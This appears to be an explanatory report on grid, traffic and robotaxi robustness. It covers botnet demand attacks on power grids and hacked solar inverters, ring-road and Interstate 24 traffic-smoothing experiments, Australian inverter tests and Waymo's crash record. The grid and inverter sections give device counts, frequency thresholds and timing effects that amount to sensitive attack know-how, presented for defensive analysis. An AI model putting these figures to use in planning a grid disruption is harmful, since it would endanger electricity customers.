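| Huang and colleagues, North America | +1% | 822,000 | Nothing disconnects |
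| Huang and colleagues, North America | +10% | 8.2 million | 5% of demand shed |
| Huang and colleagues, North America | +30% | 24 million | 25% of demand shed, regions drift apart in frequency |
| Huang and colleagues, North America | −30% | 24 million | 25% of generation disconnects, then frequency recovers |

The two studies report different device numbers partly because their grids differ in size. In both, a 30 per cent attack takes about 300 air conditioners per megawatt of demand. The figure of 90,000 is low because the test grid is tiny.

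The disagreement about the 1 per cent attack is more substantial. Huang and colleagues argue that a grid that meets the N-1 rule should cope with it easily. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 MW of reserves against the loss of two nuclear units, whereas 1 per cent of its peak demand is 700 MW. They conclude that the Polish model was probably not N-1 secure to begin with. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that extra demand everywhere affects different lines than the loss of a generator does, so a grid can be ready for one and not the other. Huang and colleagues reply that evenly spread demand should raise the flow on most lines by no more than about 1 per cent, which is unlikely to trip anything.

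The studies also treat overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues remove a line as soon as it exceeds its rating, which is too strict, because operators may deliberately overload lines in an emergency. Huang and colleagues use a relay that acts only above twice the line's limit, and acts sooner when the overload is larger. By their formula, a line at 2.2 times its limit disconnects after about four seconds, but one at 1.9 times never does. That may be too lenient, because an overloaded line heats up and sags, and can then touch a tree, which their simulation doesn't include.

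Huang and colleagues make the better case on total collapse, because Soltan and colleagues concede that they did not fully model load shedding and that their cascades may be the worst case. But most people would still call an attack successful if it forced an 82 GW grid to shed 5 per cent of its load, cutting about 4 GW of supply to customers.

One of the reassuring results also leaves less margin than it may seem to. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who raises demand and then cuts it sharply once load shedding has started. The frequency settled at 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect at once. But in the study's settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so operators or automatic controls would have had half a minute to bring the frequency down. The study also assumes that hacked devices are spread evenly across the grid, so it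 doesn't test attacks that shift demand from place to place, which take few resources.

### Reserves, inertia and timing

A simple model shows why no single number of devices is enough to black out every grid. Suppose an attacker suddenly creates a shortfall $\Delta P$, and reserves then increase their output at a steady rate $r$. The shortfall closes after $\Delta P/r$ seconds. Using the swing equation from earlier, the frequency will by then have fallen by

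$$\Delta f=\frac{f_0}{2HS}\cdot\frac{\Delta P^2}{2r},$$

so the shortfall needed for a given fall is

$$\Delta P=\sqrt{\frac{4HS\,r\,\Delta f}{f_0}}.$$

In the earlier example of a 50 Hz grid with $S=30$ GVA and $H=4$ s, if reserves can add 2 GW over ten seconds, a shortfall of about 1.4 GW lowers the frequency to the load-shedding threshold of 49 Hz. That equals the demand of 1.4 million air conditioners. With half the inertia, a shortfall of 1 GW is enough. With the original inertia and reserves that respond twice as fast, it takes 2 GW. Fast batteries can therefore make up for lost inertia. In the nine-node grid of Soltan and colleagues, a rise of about 20 per cent in demand pushed the frequency past the generators' limit when inertia was low but not when it was high.

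The model assumes that all the devices reach full power at once, but Soltan and colleagues note that air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds. If demand rises that slowly in the example, reserves can keep pace and the frequency hardly falls. Water heaters are a more serious threat because they respond immediately. Overloading lines requires less precise timing, since the resulting cascades take minutes or hours.

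A grid is also more vulnerable to attack while it restarts after a blackout, because it then runs as small separate islands with little inertia. In the nine-node model, a rise of 10 to 20 per cent was enough to disrupt the restart.

An attacker who knows the grid better needs fewer devices, but detailed knowledge isn't essential. The random shifts in demand that caused such damage in the 2008 Polish model required only a rough idea of where demand was high, and an attacker can try again if the first attempt fails. Repeating an attack is less useful against load shedding. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need at least five rounds of a 10 per cent attack to use up the load available for shedding, and each round would also disconnect some of the attacker's own devices.

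Operators can prepare for such attacks by choosing how much power each generator produces. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes methods for setting these levels so that no line overloads immediately after a demand attack of a given size. Where lines can tolerate a brief overload, it describes how to check in advance that operators could clear the overload quickly by adjusting the generators.

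### Solar inverters

An attacker who hacks solar inverters can cut supply, which lowers the grid's frequency just as added demand does. In *SUN:DOWN* (2025), the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in solar equipment from three large manufacturers. It estimated that to bring Europe's grid frequency down to 49 Hz, an attacker would need to control 4.5 GW of solar capacity, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 270 GW installed there.

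Load shedding begins at 49 Hz, but according to European guidelines cited by Soltan and colleagues, a blackout is hard to avoid only below 47.5 Hz. An attacker can remove only the power that the panels are producing. If they are running at a third of capacity, removing 4.5 GW requires control of 13.5 GW of panels, or 5 per cent of the total. At night the attack has no effect.

An attack on voltage might need much less capacity. In Albustami and Taha's deliberately fragile grid, a gradual 708 MW cut in output was enough to separate one area. An attacker could use up the same margins without cutting output by changing how inverters handle reactive power. Load shedding would not help, because it leaves lines lightly loaded, which pushes the voltage up further.

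All these estimates assume the attacker already controls the devices. Real intrusions, such as the attack in Poland described in a later section, are better evidence of how hard it is to gain that control.

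## Experiments with real cars and real inverters

Simulated drivers often react instantly, and simulated inverters follow their settings exactly. Experiments with real cars and inverters avoid both assumptions, but the experiments are few and small.

### A jam with no culprit

In 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues published the first experiment in which a traffic jam formed without a bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 m long and told the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, but eventually some stopped briefly, and the cluster of stopped cars moved backwards around the track. *An accident?* (2008), a press account of the experiment, traces the jam to tiny fluctuations that grow when there are too many cars on the road.

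In *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report that the jam emerged roughly ten minutes after the cars started evenly spaced. A five-minute test would have missed it, and the circle would have seemed to have room for 22 cars.

These drivers were all normal rather than erratic, and varied their speed slightly, as everyone does. The density was 0.096 cars per metre, just above the 0.08 to 0.09 at which Tadaki and colleagues later found that jams begin. Removing the worst driver would have lowered it only to 0.091, so the jam would probably still have formed. Removing any four cars would have lowered it to a level at which traffic in the stadium flowed freely. One bad driver is also unlikely to have caused the jams in the stadium, because the 52 students there took turns at the wheel and jams kept forming in the dense sessions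 on the second day.

### One controlled car among twenty

A single car can also calm these waves. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the ring experiment in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), with 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m circle. University of Arizona employees drove all but one car. In that car, a trained driver steered while a computer could take over control of the speed. With 21 cars, the average gap was about 7.3 m, the same as in the stadium with 28 cars, the fewest that produced a jam there.

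The researchers told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. This made the effect of the controlled car easier to isolate, but probably also made the waves stronger than in ordinary traffic. The waves appeared after one to three minutes.

One controller, called FollowerStopper, drives at a target speed $U$ that an outside observer supplies, and slows down only when the gap ahead gets short. It compares the gap with three thresholds,

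$$x_k=x_k^0+\frac{w^2}{2d_k},\qquad k=1,2,3,$$

where $w$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead (zero if it isn't closing). The constants $x_k^0$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m, and the decelerations $d_k$ are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². Above the third threshold the car drives at $U$, and below the first it stops. In between, its speed rises smoothly from zero to that of the car ahead (or $U$, if lower) and then to $U$. A car that isn't closing therefore holds its target speed with any gap over 6 m, but one closing at 3 m/s starts to slow at 15 m. Because it doesn't rush to close a gap that opens ahead, it has room to absorb the next slowdown.

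A second controller needs no observer. It averages the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, and aims for that average, plus up to 1 m/s if the gap is long. In a third run, the trained driver tried to hold a given speed by watching the speedometer.

The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control. Speed variation is the standard deviation across all the cars.

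| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Own-average controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation, m/s | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard braking, events per car per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel, litres per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Flow, cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

All three runs cut speed variation by about half or more, so the basic effect seems reliable even though each method had only one run. The size of the improvements is less certain, because the comparison uses the best period. FollowerStopper cut fuel use by 43 per cent in its best period, but by only 27 per cent at its first target speed of 6.5 m/s. The evidence for a gain in flow is the weakest. After the researchers switched FollowerStopper off, flow averaged 2,133 cars an hour, more than at any time while it was on, although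 the waves were coming back.

The target speed also has to be accurate. FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. At 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead and had to brake, and a wave returned. This error of less than 2 km/h made the reduction in speed variation about a third smaller.

The controlled car's task is easier on a ring than on a motorway. Nobody can overtake it, and any wave it fails to remove comes round again, which gives it another chance. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that on a road with several lanes, a large gap may tempt other drivers to cut in.

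### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 partly automated cars over five morning rush hours (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these cars, which drove differently from the rest in one of the road's four lanes, reduced both the oscillations in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. It did so even though the surrounding drivers were ordinary commuters who could overtake or cut in, unlike the drivers on the ring.

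The size of the effect is harder to establish on a motorway than on the ring. Stern and colleagues could switch control on and off among the same 21 cars within ten minutes. On a motorway, the cars around a controlled car keep changing, waves differ from day to day, and nobody can rerun the same morning with control switched off. Five mornings are also a small sample. The share of controlled cars was probably lower than on the ring. If each of the four lanes carries 1,500 cars an hour, 100 controlled cars spread over one hour make up less than 2 per cent of the traffic, compared with almost 5 per cent on the ring.

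Researchers could measure the effect only because 276 cameras on 40 poles recorded traffic along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the road. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) notes that no other site in the United States recorded the path of every vehicle over several miles. But a wave that shrinks within view of the cameras may grow again further back.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday morning traffic recorded by these cameras in 2024 to estimate how much pollution smoother driving could avoid. The estimate is for virtual vehicles, so it doesn't measure what the 100 cars achieved.

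The same road also has one of the few real deployments of multi-agent reinforcement learning in traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes the system, whose learned policies set the speed limits on electronic signs. The paper uses the camera records to study how well the signs warn drivers in advance. The signs influence traffic only if drivers respond to them, unlike a slowing car, which affects the drivers behind it regardless.

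### Cruise control as sold

Many new cars already have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which could smooth traffic. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) tested seven models from two makes, and every one amplified disturbances at every following setting. The researchers then drove eight identical cars in a line. A 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph towards the back, or by roughly 20 per cent per car.

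The last car in the line slowed to the minimum working speed of its ACC, which then handed control back to the driver. This is a bad time for a handover because the driver has to take over during a slowdown that the automation has made worse.

These tests don't show that ACC is worse than human drivers. The researchers left that comparison for later work, and people driving without automation produced waves on both rings. The results also date from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how cars now on sale are tuned.

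### Rooftop inverters on the test bench

As with ACC, a manufacturer writes one policy for a rooftop inverter and sells it to thousands of households. Australia had about 28 GW of rooftop solar by late 2025, according to the state figures in the Clean Energy Council's *Rooftop Solar and Storage Report*. Grid operators can barely see these systems and can't control them, as the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) points out, so they need to know in advance how the inverters will react to a fault.

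Researchers at the University of New South Wales connect an inverter to two machines, one imitating solar panels and the other the grid. They create a disturbance and record whether the inverter rides through it, cuts its output or disconnects. Their first tests covered 17 common models, according to ARENA's *Addressing Barriers to Efficient Renewable Integration*. The disturbances included voltage drops lasting a tenth of a second and phase jumps, in which the wave of the alternating voltage suddenly shifts forwards or backwards. *Testing Evidence and Analysis of Rooftop PV Inverters Response to Grid Disturbances* extends the tests to 25 models and finds that inverters that complied with Australian standards could still disconnect or cut their output.

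These tests contributed to a stricter standard, which became mandatory for new installations in December 2021. In an earlier stage of the research, published by the national science agency CSIRO, every inverter tested rode through phase jumps of up to 60° without much disruption.

That reassuring result came from testing inverters one at a time. In *Topic 9*, Ahmad, Konstantinou and colleagues (2025) connected two or three to the same point. Some inverters that had stayed on when tested alone disconnected at jumps as small as 30°, particularly next to another manufacturer's units. In some tests with three inverters, all three disconnected together after a moderate jump. Three inverters from one manufacturer did better and stayed connected through disturbances that had disconnected them when tested alone. The researchers stress that they tried only some of the possible combinations, and 21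 models can form 1,330 different groups of three.

They also imitated a weak grid, such as the end of a long rural line, by adding inductance to the connection. In some cases, raising the inductance from 3 to 4 millihenries was enough to cause a disconnection. Several inverters performed better at half power than at full power, so the risk may be greatest around midday. One inverter tolerated a 20 per cent rise in voltage for 80 milliseconds but disconnected when the rise lasted 220 milliseconds.

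The exact moment of a disturbance may also matter. CSIRO's *Topic 9A* (2025) reports tests in which researchers applied the same 20° backward phase jump to one inverter at 23 points in the voltage cycle. The inverter disconnected at eight points, cut its output at nine and rode through at six. It stayed connected at one point but disconnected at the next, less than a thousandth of a second later in the cycle. Tests under existing standards mainly use the point where the voltage crosses zero, and there the inverter only cut its output. The tables give only one result per point, so some of the variation may be chance.

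The sources disagree about whether current inverters pass the standard tests. Ahmad and colleagues write that all of their inverters pass on a strong grid. The Australian Energy Market Operator, AEMO (2025), says that several of the 21 inverters in the joint research programme failed ride-through and other tests in the standard. AEMO also mentions problems interpreting the test requirements, which may explain the difference.

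### Settings in the field

An inverter that behaves well in the laboratory may behave differently once installed. AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021) examined systems installed under the 2015 standard. When frequency rose too high, 30 to 50 per cent of the sample did not respond as required, although most inverters had responded correctly in the laboratory. After a disconnection, 15 to 40 per cent did not return to full power gradually over six minutes.

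Wrong settings are one likely reason. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023) found that only 37 per cent of new installations had the correct settings in early 2022, just after the new standard became mandatory. Installers have to choose the applicable standard from a menu, and the report describes many of these menus as complex.

Several manufacturers then removed the outdated standards from their menus, and compliance rose sharply. One manufacturer that only trained installers improved less and more slowly. AEMO's latest figures, published in 2025, cover systems installed in the first half of 2024.

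| Method | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' records of internet-connected inverters | 94% |
| Smart-meter data, United Energy | 92% |
| Smart-meter data, Victorian Power Networks | 89% |
| Smart-meter data, SA Power Networks (April to June) | 82% |
| Smart-meter data, Ausgrid | 72–84% |
| Physical inspections where settings were visible | 92% |

The smart-meter method checks how each system responds to high voltage, so it can also catch settings that somebody changed later. AEMO estimates overall compliance at 80 to 90 per cent. The inspections give this estimate limited support, because inspectors could see the settings at only 40 per cent of the 1,197 sites. On their own, the inspections are consistent with a compliance rate anywhere from 37 to 97 per cent.

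Field behaviour has improved too, at least for small systems. In two disturbances in March 2024, none of the sampled systems under 30 kW that dated from after April 2023 disconnected, compared with roughly 8 to 16 per cent of older ones. The difference was smaller in a disturbance that February, and AEMO warns that the samples are small.

Systems between 30 kW and 5 MW have not improved. Those of 30 to 100 kW disconnected up to 20 times as often as smaller ones in some events. AEMO suspects the cause is a separate protection device that such sites often have, but lacks the data to confirm it. If so, correcting the inverter's settings won't help, because the other device will still disconnect the system.

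Australians installed 791 MW of small-scale solar in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Small-scale Renewable Energy Scheme*. If 10 to 20 per cent of new systems still have the wrong settings, those three months added 80 to 160 MW of wrongly configured solar. AEMO attributes most of the progress so far to voluntary action by manufacturers and wants the law to make clear who is responsible for checking settings. The government has since chosen the Clean Energy Regulator as national technical regulator for such devices.

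### Placement, numbers and intent

One well-placed car calmed twenty others on the ring, but a common type of ACC can undo this benefit even when every car behaves normally. Suppose a controlled car reduces a wave to a fifth of its size. If each car behind it amplifies the wave by 20 per cent, as in the eight-car test, the wave returns to its original size after nine cars. A city would then need controlled cars throughout the traffic, or better tuning of the ACC that people already own.

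Manufacturers have the most influence over how inverters behave. AEMO found that one company's inverters disconnected more often than others during frequency disturbances, and the company decided to correct this with a firmware update. But AEMO also reports that firmware updates have sometimes made correctly installed inverters non-compliant. Buying from several manufacturers limits the damage from one bad update, but the bench tests suggest that mixed groups of inverters can be less stable than uniform ones. Both choices need testing on the combinations that households actually have before they can be considered safe.

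None of the inverter tests found an inverter that steadies its neighbours the way the calming car does. The closest candidate is a grid-forming inverter, which generates its own voltage wave and so can help maintain the grid's voltage. CSIRO's work on a household version had reached only preliminary simulations by December 2025.

Nobody in the car experiments was trying to disrupt traffic. Stern's drivers had safety training and instructions to steer out of the circle if anything went wrong. But the results suggest what a hostile driver could do. With a target speed of 6.5 m/s, the controlled car reduced flow to 1,780 cars an hour, lower than with the original waves and 15 per cent below the flow at 7.5 m/s. A driver who wanted to obstruct the ring could have chosen a much lower speed. On a four-lane motorway most cars would overtake, so the same effect would require several hostile cars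 side by side.

The inverter tests imitate natural faults. They don't include forged commands or malicious firmware, and they can't show the effect of deliberate timing. A random 20° backward jump would have disconnected CSIRO's inverter about a third of the time, but an attacker who could choose the point in the cycle might disconnect it every time. The attacker would have to time a grid disturbance to within a millisecond, which is probably much harder than sending one bad setting to every inverter of the same make.

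## Crash records of driverless cars among human drivers

Driverless taxis share the road with people who speed, drive drunk or look at their phones. Experiments on a closed ring cannot safely include such drivers. Waymo, an Alphabet company and the leading US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its crash record is probably the best evidence on how automated cars cope with erratic drivers.

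### How often people crash

Crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. About 30 per cent of them died in crashes involving a driver over the 0.08 alcohol limit, and 29 per cent in crashes involving a speeding driver. Speeding here includes driving too fast for the conditions, as judged by a police officer. The two groups overlap, since 37 per cent of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were also over the alcohol limit, according to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026).

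Supporters of automated driving often quote a much higher figure, that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. It comes from a federal survey in which investigators recorded the last failure before each crash, usually something a driver did. But the last failure is rarely the only cause. A driver may miss a stop sign because a tree hides it, and a better-placed sign would also have prevented the crash. The figure also doesn't measure how many crashes automation would prevent, since software makes mistakes too.

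NHTSA's counts give a narrower measure. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes in 2024, 32 per cent were speeding or over the alcohol limit. The other 68 per cent include some who were distracted or tired, which is hard to establish after a crash. But many of them were in a crash because of somebody else's mistake, as can happen to a driverless car.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

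Waymo estimated that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that injured pedestrians, its estimate was 92 per cent fewer, Understanding AI reports. Waymo's newest release, which runs through June 2026, gives reductions of 82 per cent for injury crashes, 93 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 95 per cent for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. All these figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

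Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using methods they had published in a peer-reviewed journal. The crash counts come from federally required reports, and outsiders can download the data.

The researchers based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a great deal within a city. They also raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82 per cent, with no such adjustment.

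The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's count with the number of human crashes would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the researchers could not adjust the comparison for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

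### An independent check

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by judging which crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own estimate.

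Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable.

IIHS criticized the data more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

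Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo agrees that a benchmark of sober drivers would be useful but points out that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. However, drink-driving and speeding deaths would make up only 59 per cent of the national total even if none involved both, so the absence of drunk and speeding drivers probably explains only part of a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes.

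### Avoiding other people's mistakes

The totals reflect both how rarely the cars cause crashes and how well they avoid crashes that other people start. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash helps separate the two. The table covers injury crashes through June 2026, and its second column shows the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
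|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Suppose that half the human drivers in intersection crashes caused them and the other half did not. A car that never made a mistake, but could not avoid anyone else's, would then have half as many of these crashes as human drivers do. Waymo's cars have 96 per cent fewer, so they must also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused, unless their routes contain fewer dangerous turns.

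Other drivers, however, seem to run into the back of a Waymo about as often as they run into the back of anyone else. The benchmark of 169 rear-end crashes counts both vehicles, so human drivers would have been in front in about 85. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that driverless cars in the IIHS study ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than people did, so Waymo was probably in front in nearly all of its 88 rear-end crashes.

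A car can also do little to avoid being hit by vehicles from another crash. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 January 2026, a suspected drunk driver ran a red light and hit another car, and both cars slid into two Waymos, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*.

### Los Angeles

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. The fleet grew quickly over this period. Just over 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was standing still.

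The newspaper also reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement. IIHS notes that companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash until a rule change in 2025, so some of the fall may come from the new reporting threshold.

Serious injuries are a firmer measure. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles through June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 11 over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same as theirs, the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-11}$, or about one in 60,000. Waymo's true rate could still be above zero, but with 95 per cent confidence it is less than about 27 per cent of the human rate. On 26 July, a few weeks after the period ended, a collision with a Waymo near the city's convention centre critically injured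 one person, according to *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). Police were still investigating the cause.

### The 78 most serious crashes

Crash rates don't show what each driver did. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's descriptions of the 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in another 12, a vehicle or bicycle hit a moving Waymo. Four of those last 12 happened after an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. In two more crashes, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the remaining four, fault was mixed or unclear.

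In one of the 78 serious crashes, a driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose. An SUV cut in front of the Waymo, which stopped, and the SUV then reversed into it twice. This suggests that malicious drivers cause very few of the serious crashes today, though attacks could become more common for reasons unrelated to past crash rates.

The review is independent, but it relies on Waymo's own descriptions. Police records are less favourable to Waymo. Arizona's Family, a Phoenix broadcaster, collected 71 police reports of crashes involving Waymo cars and found that officers blamed the Waymo in 13 per cent of them, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The two samples differ in place, period and severity, so the shares of blame are not directly comparable.

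### Stopping in the wrong place

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where the road had no shoulder. For two minutes and 18 seconds, drivers steered round it safely. Then an SUV entering from the ramp tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

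The SUV's driver made the final mistake, but the stopped car had forced every driver leaving the ramp to manoeuvre past it. If one in 100 misjudged this, the chance of a crash would reach 50 per cent after 69 drivers.

Understanding AI concludes that nearly all of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping where it shouldn't or for too long. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area and stopped diagonally across a highway ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. One rear-end crash in the review happened after a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

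Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out the San Francisco crash, because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Requiring contact is fair in one respect, since police records don't list an untouched car as part of a crash either. But if driverless cars stop in traffic lanes more often than people do, the comparison misses some of the harm they cause. The news outlet Arizona's Family found at least one other case in which a Waymo made an error and caused a crash it wasn't part of. Nobody appears to have counted such crashes systematically.

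### Fatal crashes

According to the Denver newspaper Westword, Waymo cars had been in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, all while empty, and nobody had found the Waymo at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. SFist (2025) reports that a Tesla came off a freeway, ran red lights at nearly 90 mph and hit a car waiting at an intersection. The chain of collisions killed a 27-year-old man and his dog. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Waymo's report to the regulator, lists the Waymo's speed as zero. The Tesla's driver pleaded not guilty to vehicular manslaughter, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision*. He says the car accelerated on its own. The waiting cars had the same options whether the driver or the Tesla was at fault.

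In Tempe on 14 September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist ran into a turning Waymo. A Chevrolet Camaro then hit him, and its driver left the scene. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) puts the second impact seconds after the first. Waymo says the gap was less than a second and that its car was yielding to a pedestrian. Detectives traced the Camaro to a 19-year-old who had been in a bar beforehand, and police have submitted charges.

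The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. A driver hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo had slowed beforehand.

On 16 November 2026, a truck hit a Waymo at a traffic light in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo in the next lane. The first Waymo also hit the vehicle behind it. Nobody had died when the first reports appeared. Waymo says the truck was doing over 80 mph on a 35 mph road, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. Police said speed may have contributed but had no estimate of it. One person, the driver who caused the impact, had life-threatening injuries, according to local coverage summarised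 in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

### When the response adds to the harm

The Cruise case of October 2023 began much like the one in Dallas. In San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and then Waymo's main competitor. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

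The human driver started the crash, and the robotaxi may have been unable to avoid the first impact. The dragging, however, resulted entirely from the robotaxi's policy of pulling over after a collision. This is normally sensible because it clears the lane, but it can seriously injure a person trapped under the car.

Staying put after a crash can also be wrong. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard from 35 mph, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stopped on top of it for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. A fixed rule to move or to stay will fail in one of these cases, so a car needs to find out where the injured person is, or quickly reach a human who can.

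### Replaying real fatal crashes

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and reran them in simulation with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose action had set off the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to react.

The responder's score is more relevant to robustness than the perfect score as initiator, because the erratic driver is still on the road when the car is the responder. As initiator, the car takes that driver's place, which makes a perfect score less impressive. If a drunk driver caused a crash by running a red light at twice the speed limit, any car that stops at red lights would prevent it.

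However, the 82 per cent figure compares the software only with human responders who failed to avoid a crash, because drivers who swerved in time are not in the records. Waymo therefore also used a much tougher test, comparing its software with a model of an ideal driver who is always attentive and never tired. Fortune (2023) reports that the software avoided more of the simulated fatal crashes than this model did. But Waymo built both the software and the simulation, and crashes in one Phoenix suburb may not represent those elsewhere.

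The crash record of real driverless cars fits the simulation fairly well. The large reduction in crashes at intersections suggests that responding in time often prevents them, but the fatal crashes show that it can't when a car is waiting in a queue and has nowhere to go. Slowing down may not be enough for a moving car either. In Los Angeles in September 2026, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes in the wrong direction and hit a Waymo head-on as the Waymo slowed to yield, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

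### Fault and avoidability

Police decide who broke a rule, which doesn't settle whether the other driver could have prevented the crash. In Denver on 27 August 2026, a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, as state law requires even at an unmarked crossing. Westword reports that police cited the rear driver for following too closely and saw no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rear driver would also be at fault, even if the stop was needless, as long as the Waymo braked no harder than the assumed limit.

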